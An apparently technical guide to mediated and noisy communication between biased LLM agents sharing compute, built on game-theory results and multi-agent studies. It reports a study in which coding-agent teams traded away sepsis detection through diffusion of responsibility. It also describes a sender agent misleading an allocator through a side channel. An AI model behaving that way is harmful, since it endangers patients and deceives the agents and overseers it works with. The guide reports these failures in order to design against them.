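| Bias b | Plain messages | Best relay | Fixed action rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0625 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.075 |

The fixed rule beats the best relay at every bias between 0 and 1/2. At b = 1/10, it removes 72% of the loss left by plain messages, while the relay removes 3%. The fixed rule also helps the sender, whose average loss at b = 1/4 is 0.146 with plain messages, 0.125 with the best relay and 0.042 with the fixed rule. A builder who can hard-code the receiver should therefore try a fixed cap before any of the three protocols.

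An allocator free to choose couldn't stick to this rule. It would subtract the bias from each request, which would start the unravelling described earlier.

The rule also works well with the senders described in the last section. A sender that reports the state plus its bias already behaves as the rule assumes. Subtracting the bias from the report would serve the receiver even better, but only until the sender adapts. Under the cap, the sender never gains by asking for more than it wants, so it has no reason to adapt. If the sender instead reports its need honestly, the loss falls to b³/3, or 0.005 at b = 1/4.

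The builder's estimate of the bias can be fairly rough. If the true bias is 1/4 and the estimate is off by 0.1 in either direction, the loss stays below 0.045.

However, the rule over-grants. At b = 1/4, the average grant is 0.625, compared with 0.5 from a free receiver. The squared error already accounts for this excess, but if the pool has a hard limit, there may not be enough compute to honour the grants.

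The builder can't impose a fixed rule on a receiver that belongs to someone else, as when a project agent asks another company's agent for spare capacity. The builder can only propose an action. A rule that the receiver's owner can override at will is also only a recommendation, so the b(1 − b)/3 limit applies again. A fixed rule also works poorly if the receiver has to combine the report with facts that the builder can't list in advance, such as a sudden hardware failure.

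### How many trials would show the gain

A small gain is hard to confirm as well as hardly worth having. Suppose the builder runs some trial episodes with plain messages and an equal number with the best relay, using states that the builder knows. The builder wants a 5% significance test with an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The number of episodes needed in each arm is

n = 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂)/g²,

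where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the squared error in the two arms and g is the difference between their means.

For the relay rule that Goltsman and colleagues describe, both variances at b = 1/4 are 1/180 and the gain is 1/48, so the builder needs about 200 episodes per arm. That number rises to about 1,200 at b = 0.2, about 7,600 at b = 0.4, and about 34,000 at b = 0.1, where the gain is only 0.0008.

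Running both arms on the same states removes some of the noise. The builder then needs about 120 states at b = 1/4 and 11,000 at b = 1/10. Detecting the larger gain from a fixed action rule takes only about 30 episodes per arm at b = 1/4 and 20 at b = 1/10.

All these numbers are calculated for agents that play their equilibrium strategies exactly. Language models add variation, so the builder should estimate the variances from a pilot run.

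### Reducing the conflict instead

The builder may be able to change what the sender wants, for example by rewarding the project agent partly for how well the whole pool performs. A modest change can reduce the loss as much as a protocol does. With plain messages, cutting the bias from 0.25 to 0.204, which is less than a fifth, lowers the loss to 1/16, the same as the best relay achieves at 0.25. Cutting it to 0.144 matches the fixed action rule.

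In the most thorough version, a single agent handles every project's request and divides the compute among them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with teams in which each user had a separate agent, testing up to five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated environments.

One environment closely resembles the compute example. Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. One researcher needed results for a launch decision on Monday, while another said Friday would be fine. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best achievable value.

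| Model | Team without messages | Team with messages | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Messages helped a lot, but a single agent still scored more than twice as high as a team that could talk.

Conflicting goals don't explain the whole difference, because many agents did nothing. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took some action, compared with only 10% and 25% in teams of 16. Dividing work among agents can also lower performance even when they share a goal. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a matched single agent on ten benchmarks, using the older model GPT-4.1. At most one workflow beat the single agent on average accuracy, and the other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

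The remedies in *Worse Together* also suggest that much of the loss came from poor organisation. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own, which raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent. The comparison somewhat favours the lead, because even in the basic version it was told to spend tokens where they did the most good, while the single agent was asked only to do its best for everyone. Still, a lead that hears from several project agents is much like the allocator in the running example, and it achieved these gains with ordinary messages.

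In a second environment, four agents competed to get software fixes merged before a release deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a single Opus 5 agent. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's priorities and had a lead announce which fix to drop, both models' teams rose to 97%, though with only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead. A shared ranking can therefore provide much of the benefit of replacing the team with a single agent, provided that the agents follow it.

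In a third environment, agents placed group orders and bookings, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Agents often acted before reading the request, a fault that no relay would fix. Among team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request in 94–99%, but had the message in its context in time in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, this rescued 73% of the episodes, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the check. A builder who measures a high loss should rule out unread messages before blaming the bias.

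Merging the agents isn't always possible. For instance, several people's agents can already add items to a shared DoorDash cart, and those people may not want a single agent to handle everyone's affairs.

Using a single agent does not necessarily remove the conflict either. In the token-budget scenarios, the agent's opening message described everyone's needs candidly, including the job that could wait until Friday. But if each project team writes its own description and wants more than its share, the descriptions will be biased, and the single agent becomes a receiver facing several biased human senders.

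## Building a trusted relay

If a builder can neither hard-code the receiver's action nor put one agent in charge of everything, a trusted relay can still reduce the receiver's loss to the b(1 − b)/3 limit. At b = 1/4, this relay is a small program with one cutoff, two possible recommendations and a biased coin flip.

### Why the relay has to randomise

A relay that only forwards or censors reports adds nothing, because the sender could do the same itself. For example, a relay might tell the allocator only whether the report was below or above 1/6. The allocator would then grant 1/12 after "below 1/6" and 7/12 after "above 1/6". An agent whose project needs 0.15 wants 0.4, which is closer to 7/12 than to 1/12, so it would falsely report a need above 1/6.

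Agents with small needs are reluctant to admit them because doing so leads to a very small grant. A relay can increase that grant by sometimes giving the low recommendation after a high report too. The allocator then can't be sure that a low recommendation means a small need, so it grants more than 1/12, and these agents become willing to admit their small needs.

The agent can't do this mixing itself. If its project needs 0.6, it wants 0.85, so it would never send the low message, even one time in ten. Someone else has to pick the message at random, and the allocator must not see the result of that random draw.

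Goltsman and colleagues proved that every optimal relay randomises after some reports, except at biases such as 1/8, where plain messages work as well as any relay can.

### The rule at b = 1/4

Their general formula gives this rule for the running example:

| Report | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 1/6 or above | 7/12 with probability 0.9, otherwise 1/4 |

No sender gains by lying. A low report always leads to a grant of 1/4. A high report leads to 1/4 a tenth of the time and to 7/12 otherwise, so a sender does better with a high report only if it prefers 7/12 to 1/4. A sender at the boundary, in state 1/6, wants 5/12, which is 1/6 away from both grants. Senders below the boundary prefer 1/4, and senders above it prefer 7/12. A sender in state 0 gets the 1/4 it wants, so the protocol also passes the test of optimality derived in the last section.

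Obedience requires each recommendation to equal the average state when the relay makes it. The relay recommends 7/12 only for states between 1/6 and 1, whose average is 7/12. The recommendation 1/4 has two sources. States below 1/6 account for 1/6 of all cases, and noise after high reports accounts for another 5/6 × 0.1 = 1/12. Two thirds of low recommendations therefore come from states averaging 1/12, and one third from states averaging 7/12:

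2/3 × 1/12 + 1/3 × 7/12 = 1/4.

The allocator does best to grant 1/4, even though it knows that the project needs more in a third of these cases.

The allocator grants 1/4 in a quarter of cases and 7/12 in the rest, so the variance of its grants is 1/48. Subtracting this from 1/12 gives a loss of 1/16.

For any bias b from 1/8 up to 1/2, the formula simplifies to a cutoff of (1 − 2b)/3, a low recommendation of b, a high recommendation of (2 − b)/3 and a noise probability of (8b − 1)/(8(1 + b)). At b = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.067 and the noise probability is nearly 0.2. Smaller biases need more intervals. Other optimal rules exist, and a noisy channel with no relay can produce the same outcome, as the next section explains.

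The rule also recovers from mistakes. Suppose senders start with a cutoff of 0.25 instead of 1/6. An allocator that notices will grant 0.24 and 0.625, and the senders' best cutoff then becomes 0.183. After another round it is 0.169, close to 1/6. With plain messages at this bias, the same adjustments drive the cutoff down to zero. However, babbling is still an equilibrium under this rule.

### Computing a rule for other cases

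The formulas above apply only when the states are equally likely, the bias is constant and the losses are squared. Otherwise, the builder can divide the states and actions into a finite grid and use a computer to find the rule.

Let pᵢ be the probability of state i. Let Rᵢⱼ and Sᵢⱼ be the losses of the receiver and the sender when the receiver takes action j in state i. The unknowns are the xᵢⱼ, the probabilities that the relay recommends action j after report i. The builder minimises the receiver's expected loss,

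Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ xᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ,

under three sets of conditions:

- **Probabilities:** xᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every report i.
- **Truthfulness:** Σⱼ xᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ ≤ Σⱼ xₖⱼ Sᵢⱼ for every true state i and every false report k.
- **Obedience:** Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢⱼ Rᵢₖ for every recommendation j and every other action k.

The left side of the truthfulness condition is the sender's loss from reporting state i correctly, and the right side is its loss from reporting k instead. The obedience condition compares following recommendation j with taking action k instead, averaged over the states that lead to j. Every line is linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

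The code can be checked against the running example. With 12 equally likely states (1/24, 3/24, ..., 23/24) and 13 actions (0, 1/12, ..., 1), the program has 156 unknowns and 288 truthfulness and obedience conditions. The rule in the table satisfies all of them with a loss of 0.0619, so if the solver returns a higher minimum, there is a mistake in its conditions.

An exactly optimal design often leaves an agent indifferent between complying and deviating, so a small error can make it deviate. The builder can require that truthfulness be slightly better for the agent than lying, though this slightly raises the loss.

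The best relay can be easier to compute than the best plain conversation. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with finitely many states and actions, it is NP-hard even to decide whether some equilibrium of plain messages gives the receiver more than babbling does. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because the sender may use only messages that are best for it in each state, while the receiver's reply to a message depends on which states lead to it. Each strategy therefore depends on the other, whereas a relay's rule fixes both at once.

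The hardness result applies to worst cases. Babichenko and colleagues give efficient methods for finding the sender's best equilibrium when the receiver has only two actions or the number of states is fixed. Their proof that approximation is hard covers only errors smaller than about 1/114,000 of the range of payoffs, so it doesn't rule out efficient methods with larger errors. A builder can still use the linear program as a benchmark. If the agents' measured loss with plain messages is already close to the program's minimum, a relay isn't worth building.

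### When both parties know something

A relay can draw on more information when two agents each hold private information. Goltsman and colleagues note that even censoring can then be useful, because deciding what to withhold may require both reports, and neither agent has both.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analyses a dispute between two parties who each know only their own strength. The paper is about war, but two companies' agents competing for a shared cluster could be in a similar position if failing to agree wasted part of the computing time.

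Suppose 100 units are at stake and a fight reduces them to 70. Each party is strong or weak with equal probability. A strong party takes all 70 from a weak one, and equals get 35 each. A strong party that knows nothing about its opponent expects 52.5 from fighting, so it refuses an equal split. The best relay takes both reports in private and then acts as follows:

| Reports | What the relay does |
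|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise walks out and the parties fight |

Walking out deters weak parties from claiming strength. If the other party is truthful, a weak party expects 43.75 whether it tells the truth or lies.

Confidentiality keeps strong parties from fighting. When the relay recommends "50–50" to a strong party, its opponent is strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7. Fighting is therefore worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, the same as accepting. If the strong party learned that its opponent was weak, it would fight, because fighting would be worth 70. So the relay can recommend an equal split to a strong and a weak party, who couldn't agree on one after telling each other the truth.

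This relay produces a peaceful outcome 87.5% of the time. A relay whose recommendations always gave away the opponent's strength would manage 80%.

Hörner and colleagues proved that in this model a relay with no enforcement power secures peace as often as an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides. This result doesn't hold in the compute example, where a fixed action rule beats the best relay. The relay's advantage over direct talk also depends on the share of strong parties. If only a third are strong, the best relay reveals the opponent's type, and direct talk with a public lottery does just as well.

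### What people did with the optimal relay

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested this relay on 144 participants, mostly students, who played for money. In one version, pairs sent messages directly to each other and then made demands. In another, they reported to a computer that followed the optimal rule, which stayed on screen throughout. In a third, another participant acted as the relay and could recommend anything.

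| Share of strong players | Channel | Weak players who admitted it | Peaceful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Direct messages | 31% | 57% |
| 1/2 | Computer relay | 57% | 55% |
| 1/2 | Human relay | 38% | 50% |
| 1/3 | Direct messages | 30% | 49% |
| 1/3 | Computer relay | 64% | 46% |
| 1/3 | Human relay | 49% | 40% |

The computer relay made weak players about twice as honest, as the theory predicts, but it didn't make peace more common. In theory, it should have led to peace in 87.5% of cases when half the players were strong and in 77.8% when a third were.

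When half the players were strong, weak players still lied often enough that the computer walked out more than it should have. Strong players who had reported truthfully also rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

Those rejections made sense. If everyone tells the truth, a strong player offered 50 is indifferent between accepting and fighting. Casella and colleagues proved that any lying, however rare, makes rejection the best reply for every truthful strong player. Fighting is also the better choice if other strong players reject such offers. The participants accepted these offers more often than this theory predicts, probably because a wrong choice reduced their payoff only slightly.

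The compute example is less fragile because an allocator can adjust its grant slightly when the reports are slightly off, whereas these players could only accept or reject. But the experiment shows the risk of rules that rely on exact indifference. When half the players are strong, the relay that hides nothing achieves peace 7.5 percentage points less often in theory, but a few lies don't make its recommendations collapse. The experiment also shows why a builder shouldn't judge a relay only by how honest the reports are.

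### From the rule to a running system

The theory assumes a perfect relay. A software relay has to be built with each of the properties the theory assumes, and the running example shows what happens when one fails.

**The allocator must not see the project agent's report.** If it did, it would grant 1/12 after a low report whatever the relay recommended, and project agents would stop making low reports. The report is likely to leak through shared logs, shared memory or a common workspace.

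**The relay needs a fixed, published rule.** Both agents have to know the cutoff and the noise probability, because their incentives depend on these values. If the relay adjusts its rule whenever the pool is busy, each version needs its own checks.

**The coin flip should be unpredictable and hidden.** If the project agent can predict the result, it can time its requests to avoid the noise. If the allocator can see the result, it can identify which low recommendations are genuine. The relay should use the operating system's cryptographic random number generator, not a generator seeded with the time or the request number.

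**The relay should draw noise only once per decision.** If an agent that reports high and receives a low recommendation can resubmit the request once, the probability that noise leaves it with a low recommendation falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The average state behind a low recommendation then falls from 0.25 to 0.107. An allocator that notices will grant 0.107, which removes the incentive to admit small needs. Splitting one job into several requests has a similar effect, as does automatic retry code written without the relay in mind.

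**No side channel.** The relay's response time, message length and wording can all reveal the report. A bare number sent after a fixed delay reveals much less. The project agent may also write to the allocator directly and claim that the low recommendation was only noise. A strategic allocator would ignore this claim, since at b = 1/4 agents with small needs would make it too. Language models often trust such messages too much, as earlier sections described, so the builder should block direct messages from the project agent to the allocator.

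**The relay should have no stake in the outcome.** It shouldn't gain from large grants, high utilisation or a quick agreement. Hörner and colleagues' relay must be willing to walk out, and a relay rewarded for each agreement would have an incentive to stay.

### What to build the relay from

When one organisation runs both agents, a short program is the obvious choice for the relay. It reads the reported number, compares it with the cutoff, draws a random number and writes a recommendation. A reviewer can check this in a few minutes. The program should keep its log where an auditor can read it but the agents can't, because the recommendation and the random number together reveal the report.

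If the agents belong to different companies, each company has to trust whoever runs the program. Secure hardware reduces this problem by running the program in an isolated part of a processor and signing a statement of which code is running, so both companies can verify the rule. They must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips by observing their timing or memory use.

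Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed in 2000 that two players can replace a third-party relay with an exchange of encrypted messages, provided that neither has enough computing power to break the encryption. Their result covers games in which the relay only coordinates the players' moves. The compute relay also takes a private report, so replacing it requires the more general technique of secure two-party computation. The allocator would then learn the recommendation without seeing the report or the coin, and the project agent would learn neither the coin nor the recommendation.

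Later work found a gap in the game theory. A protocol has to give each player a reason to continue at every step, but early versions relied on empty threats, meaning punishments that a player wouldn't want to carry out when the time came. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that for some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the relay without such threats. But *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a variant of the 2000 protocol that avoids them for a certain class of games. A builder would have to check which case applies. The familiar problem of a player quitting as soon as it has its own result matters less in the compute example because only the allocator receives a result. The protocol must still stop the allocator from rerunning it on the same report, since a few extra draws would reveal which side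 of the cutoff the report was on.

Four or more agents can reproduce a relay's outcome just by talking to each other, according to results from the early 1990s recounted in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023). *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) sets out how many agents this takes when some collude or act maliciously, and how cryptography lowers the number. A relay can be a ten-line program, so few builders will want to add two agents to a conversation to avoid writing one. These methods are for organisations that have no third party they both trust.

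### Why a language model makes a poor relay

A language model given the relay's rule in a prompt would probably understand it but couldn't carry it out, because language models are bad at making random choices.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a test in which a model made each kind of random choice 200 times. When asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers, though not always the same ones.

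*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When each draw was a separate request, as it would be for a relay, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. Models did slightly better when they produced 1,000 draws in a single response, with a median pass rate of 7%. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability, which is closest to the relay's own task. The models struggled with this too, and collecting many answers and keeping the last one or a random one didn't look like a practical remedy.

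An allocator that checks past outcomes will quickly stop following the compute relay's recommendations if the noise level is wrong. If the model always recommends 7/12 after a high report, the average state behind a recommendation of 1/4 is 1/12. If it adds noise 30% of the time instead of 10%, that average is 0.38. The model also may not be neutral, as the *Value Leakage* experiments showed.

A model can call an external random number generator for the coin flip, but it still has to read the report correctly, apply the cutoff and add nothing to the recommendation. A program already does all this, so using a model only adds ways for the relay to fail.

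It is reasonable to use a model to turn a long project report into a number for the program, but models change what they pass on. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent texts through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each told to share the important parts with the next agent. Of 26 facts in a short news story, 8.8 survived on average, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but hedged statements had a half-life of one step, and percentages lasted only one to three steps.

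The chains also made texts similarly assertive. Ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners began with assertiveness scores between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale, and all ended near 4.4. A model that does something similar to project reports would make desperate and mild requests look alike.

A relay is one step, not a hundred, and the instruction to share "the important parts" encouraged the model to leave things out. The wording of such instructions matters. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reran an earlier telephone-game study in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the meaning drifted significantly faster. The drift didn't differ significantly from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the p-value was 0.08, which is weak evidence that the two were the same.

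A builder who needs a model at this point should ask explicitly for accuracy and compare the model's number with the original on a sample of reports.

### Who is responsible for the result

This kind of relay doesn't check whether the pool is overbooked or whether a grant would leave a safety-critical project short of resources. The agents on either side may assume that someone else checks.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can pass unnoticed in this way. The study compared a single coding agent with a team in which a project manager split the task among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and shared the same goals, so none had a reason to distort anything.

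In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Teams tended to sacrifice safety. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent with Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6. The gap was only about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a team's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another.

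Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Coders working on one module were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The link was weaker for the recommender, where it appeared consistently only in runs with Opus 4.7. Another Claude model classified the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's final outcome, which could have biased its classifications.

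Having coders review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the project manager didn't close the sepsis gap either, which is a bad sign for designs that route every warning through a central agent. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for everyone, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model. The safety lead alone worked with most models, and the specification alone gave a modest and uneven benefit.

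Srinivasan and colleagues studied coordinators rather than relays, and their agents were cooperative. Still, the finding suggests making one agent responsible for the state of the whole pool and letting it stop a grant. That agent shouldn't be the relay, which must have no stake in the outcome. The responsible agent also shouldn't pass private reports to the allocator, so it is better if it sees only totals until the grants are final and individual reports after that.

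### Tests that show a relay failing

The builder can test the relay program without any agents. At b = 1/4, 1,000 reports above the cutoff should produce about 100 low recommendations, and a correct program would produce a count outside 81 to 119 about one time in twenty. The rate of low recommendations should be the same for reports of 0.2 and 0.9, and it should not depend on the time of day or on whether the previous recommendation was low.

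The next test runs the real agents on states the builder knows. After about 400 episodes, the builder averages the true states behind each recommendation. The average should be close to 1/4 for the low recommendation and 7/12 for the other. With roughly 100 low recommendations, the low average has a standard error of about 0.03, so the hidden retry described above, which lowers it to 0.107, would be easy to detect. The test also detects dishonest reports and a faulty coin, but it doesn't show which fault is the cause.

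The builder can look for the cause by comparing the project agent's reports with the true states. A false report makes little difference when the true state is close to the cutoff. But an agent that reports a high need when its project needs almost nothing either hasn't understood the rule or expects the allocator not to follow it.

To test for side channels, the builder gives the allocator a low recommendation, along with everything else it would normally see, and asks it to guess whether the report was below 1/6. Without a leak, the allocator does best by always guessing "below", which is right two thirds of the time. If the allocator, or a classifier trained on the same data, does reliably better, information is getting around the relay.

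Obedience needs its own test, because an allocator may follow the relay for the wrong reason. The builder can tell the allocator that the relay ignores reports and picks its recommendations at random, in which case the allocator should grant 1/2 every time. If it keeps following the recommendations, it trusts the relay because of its name rather than its rule, and it wouldn't notice if someone tampered with the program. Following random recommendations in the same proportions as before would give a loss of 0.104, which is worse than the 0.083 from no communication.

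Finally, the builder compares the whole system with the relay to the same agents using plain messages. A loss near 1/16 with the relay and near 1/12 without it would match the theory. If the plain messages do better, the sender is probably over-revealing, and the builder should remove the relay.

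## Adding noise to messages

The relay described above reads a private report before adding noise, but no intermediary has to read the report if the channel itself is noisy. Blume and colleagues trace this idea to Roger Myerson's textbook *Game Theory* (1991), in which one player can write to another only by carrier pigeon, and the pigeon arrives half the time. The informed player sends the pigeon in only one of two possible states. If it arrives, the other player knows the state. If it doesn't, it may have been lost or never sent. Both players do better than they would with a reliable messenger.

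The same approach works for a project agent. Suppose a project needs either nothing or 0.4 of the pool, with equal probability, and the agent's bias is 0.25. With reliable messages, an agent whose project needs nothing would get nothing if it said so. It wants 0.25, which is closer to 0.4 than to 0, so it claims to need 0.4. The allocator learns nothing, grants 0.2 every time and has a loss of 0.04.

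Now suppose only agents with a need send the pigeon. The allocator grants 0.4 when the pigeon arrives. When no pigeon arrives, the project still needs 0.4 with probability 1/3, so the allocator grants 0.133. An agent with no need gets 0.133 by staying silent, which is 0.117 less than it wants. Sending a pigeon would sometimes get it 0.4, which is 0.15 more than it wants, so it does better by staying silent. The allocator's loss falls to 0.027.

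### How noise can add information

Blume and colleagues study a channel where messages are numbers between 0 and 1, and noise replaces some of them with numbers drawn uniformly from the same range. Both agents know the noise level, ε.

When noise replaces a message, the receiver learns nothing from the replacement. The receiver also can't tell which messages were replaced, so it has to hedge its response to some genuine ones.

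The benefit of adding noise is that agents are less tempted to exaggerate. As with the relay, a low message leads to a larger grant because it might be only noise, so an agent with a small need has less reason to hide that need.

At b = 1/4, noise helps much more than it hurts. With 10% noise, the sender can credibly reveal whether the need is above or below 1/6. If the receiver always got that information intact, its loss would fall from 0.083 to 0.049. The replaced messages add 0.003 and the hedging adds 0.010, which brings the loss to 0.0625, the lowest any protocol can reach at this b. At b = 0.1, plain messages already work fairly well, and noise lowers the loss by less than 0.001 overall.

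Noise also keeps senders from abandoning "low", which is how plain messages fail at b = 1/4. If very few senders say "low", most "low" messages are replacements, so the allocator grants close to 1/2 in response, and this attracts senders back to "low".

*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) points out that the mechanism is absent when an agent wants approval regardless of the facts, like the job applicant mentioned earlier or a project agent that always wants the whole pool.

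### The code that the agents need

The result depends on how the agents use the available messages. At b = 1/4, a sender whose project needs less than 1/6 picks a number at random from almost the whole range. Every other sender sends one reserved number, say 1. A random replacement almost never equals 1, so the allocator can infer from a 1 that the project needs at least 1/6, and it grants 7/12. Any other number comes from a low-need sender or from the noise, and the allocator grants 1/4.

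The reverse code, in which low-need senders share one number and the rest spread out, fails because the noise would lower the grants for large needs instead of raising the grant for small ones. Blume and colleagues show that no two-interval equilibrium exists under this code when the bias is 1/4 or more.

An approximation of the right code keeps most of the gain. At b = 1/4, the loss is 0.063 with ten possible messages, nine for low needs and one for high needs. It rises only to 0.065 with just the words "low" and "high" and noise that picks either one equally often.

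Agents also need to choose randomly among the low messages, which language models do badly, as the last section described. If a model nearly always picks 42 to signal a low need, the allocator can recognise most other low numbers as replacements, and the noise no longer protects the agents that admit small needs.

Discarding messages instead of replacing them avoids this problem, and Blume and colleagues show that it gives the same result. At b = 1/4, a project agent sends a priority request if its project needs at least 1/6 of the pool, and otherwise stays silent. The channel discards one request in ten. The allocator grants 7/12 of the pool when it receives a request and 1/4 when it doesn't. The outcome is the same as with the relay, but the only information the channel program receives is whether the agent made a request.

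The builder has to tell both agents which code to use, because a noisy channel usually has a continuum of equilibria even with a fixed number of intervals, and babbling is always possible. Higher noise levels permit more intervals. At b = 1/4, any noise level above about 17% allows infinitely many intervals, but an equilibrium with more intervals isn't necessarily better for either agent.

### Choosing the noise level

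For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, the best noise level equals the relay's noise probability. This level follows from three conditions. The first is that the grant after a low message must be b, because the earlier proof showed that a protocol is optimal when a sender in state 0 gets exactly what it wants.

The second condition sets the cutoff t. A sender at the cutoff must be indifferent between the grant b and the grant (1 + t)/2, which is the average need above the cutoff:

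t + b = ½(b + (1 + t)/2), and so t = (1 − 2b)/3.

Third, the receiver must actually want to grant b after a low message. Genuine low messages make up (1 − ε)t of all cases, with an average need of t/2. Replacements make up ε of all cases, with an average need of 1/2. The receiver's best grant is the average over both groups:

b = ((1 − ε)t²/2 + ε/2)/((1 − ε)t + ε).

Substituting t gives ε/(1 − ε) = (8b − 1)/9, and so

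ε = (8b − 1)/(8(1 + b)).

Smaller biases need more intervals. If N is 1/√(2b) rounded up, the general formula given by Blume and colleagues is

ε = (1 − 2b(N − 1)²)(1 − 2bN²)/(4N(N − 1)(b + b²N(N − 1) − 1)).

The last column below shows the noise level above which this kind of code does worse than the best plain messages.

| Bias b | Best noise level | Worse than plain messages above |
|---|---|---|
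| 0.10 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 0.20 | 6.25% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 10% | Never |
| 0.30 | 13.5% | Never |
| 0.40 | 19.6% | Never |

At b = 0.1, adding noise is barely worthwhile. The best noise level is 1 message in 126, and a channel that accidentally loses 3% of its messages is already past the point where noise helps.

At b = 1/4, the exact level matters much less, provided that both agents know it and adjust to it:

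| Noise level | Cutoff | Grant after a low message | Grant after a high message | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.127 | 0.191 | 0.564 | 0.064 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.0625 |
| 20% | 0.213 | 0.319 | 0.606 | 0.064 |
| 50% | 0.281 | 0.421 | 0.640 | 0.072 |

Even a channel that discards half of all requests beats one that delivers them all, at a loss of 0.072 against 0.083.

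Some individual errors are large, even though the average doesn't show them. With 10% noise, a project that needs the entire pool gets only a quarter of it one time in ten. If that is unacceptable, the builder shouldn't use noise, however good the average is.

If the system already loses some requests, the builder should count those losses towards the target loss rate. If a channel accidentally loses 3% of its requests, the builder needs to discard only 7.2% of the rest to reach a total loss of 10%.

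### Software that removes the noise

Most messaging software is designed to hide noise introduced during transmission. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected communication faults into teams of language-model agents in more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks. When they corrupted network packets, the agents never accepted a damaged message, and the corruption usually had no visible effect. Network protocols detect damage using checksums, which are short numbers computed from a message, and resend whatever is missing. Designers who want to add noise therefore have to add it to the complete message rather than its packets, after the sender has finished writing and before the receiver reads it.

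Retry code can still remove the noise there. A single hidden retry cuts 10% noise to 1%, as the last section explained. Receipts cause the same problem less directly, because an agent that doesn't get one knows its request was lost and can send another. The channel should either send no receipts or send one for every request, including those it discards.

Duplicates are just as harmful. If an agent sends three copies of a request and the channel decides separately whether to drop each one, a 10% drop rate removes all three only once in a thousand times. The channel should therefore make one random draw and apply the result to every copy. Zhou and colleagues found that duplicated packets never reached the agents as duplicate messages, but retries consistently did.

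Agents may also recover information without retry code. In tasks on an administrative website, Zhou and colleagues deleted a tool result before it reached the team. In 82 of 110 runs with one model, the team later obtained another table of results, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which the team obtained no other table all failed. An allocator that can query the project agent or look up its job queue could recover information obscured by noise in the same way.

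A second path has a similar effect. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the final handoff of evidence in these tasks, teams with one path to the deciding agent never succeeded, while teams with an additional direct path succeeded in 94–100% of runs. The extra path helps when the agents share a goal, but it defeats deliberate noise. Any log, shared workspace or copied message that the allocator can read is a second path.

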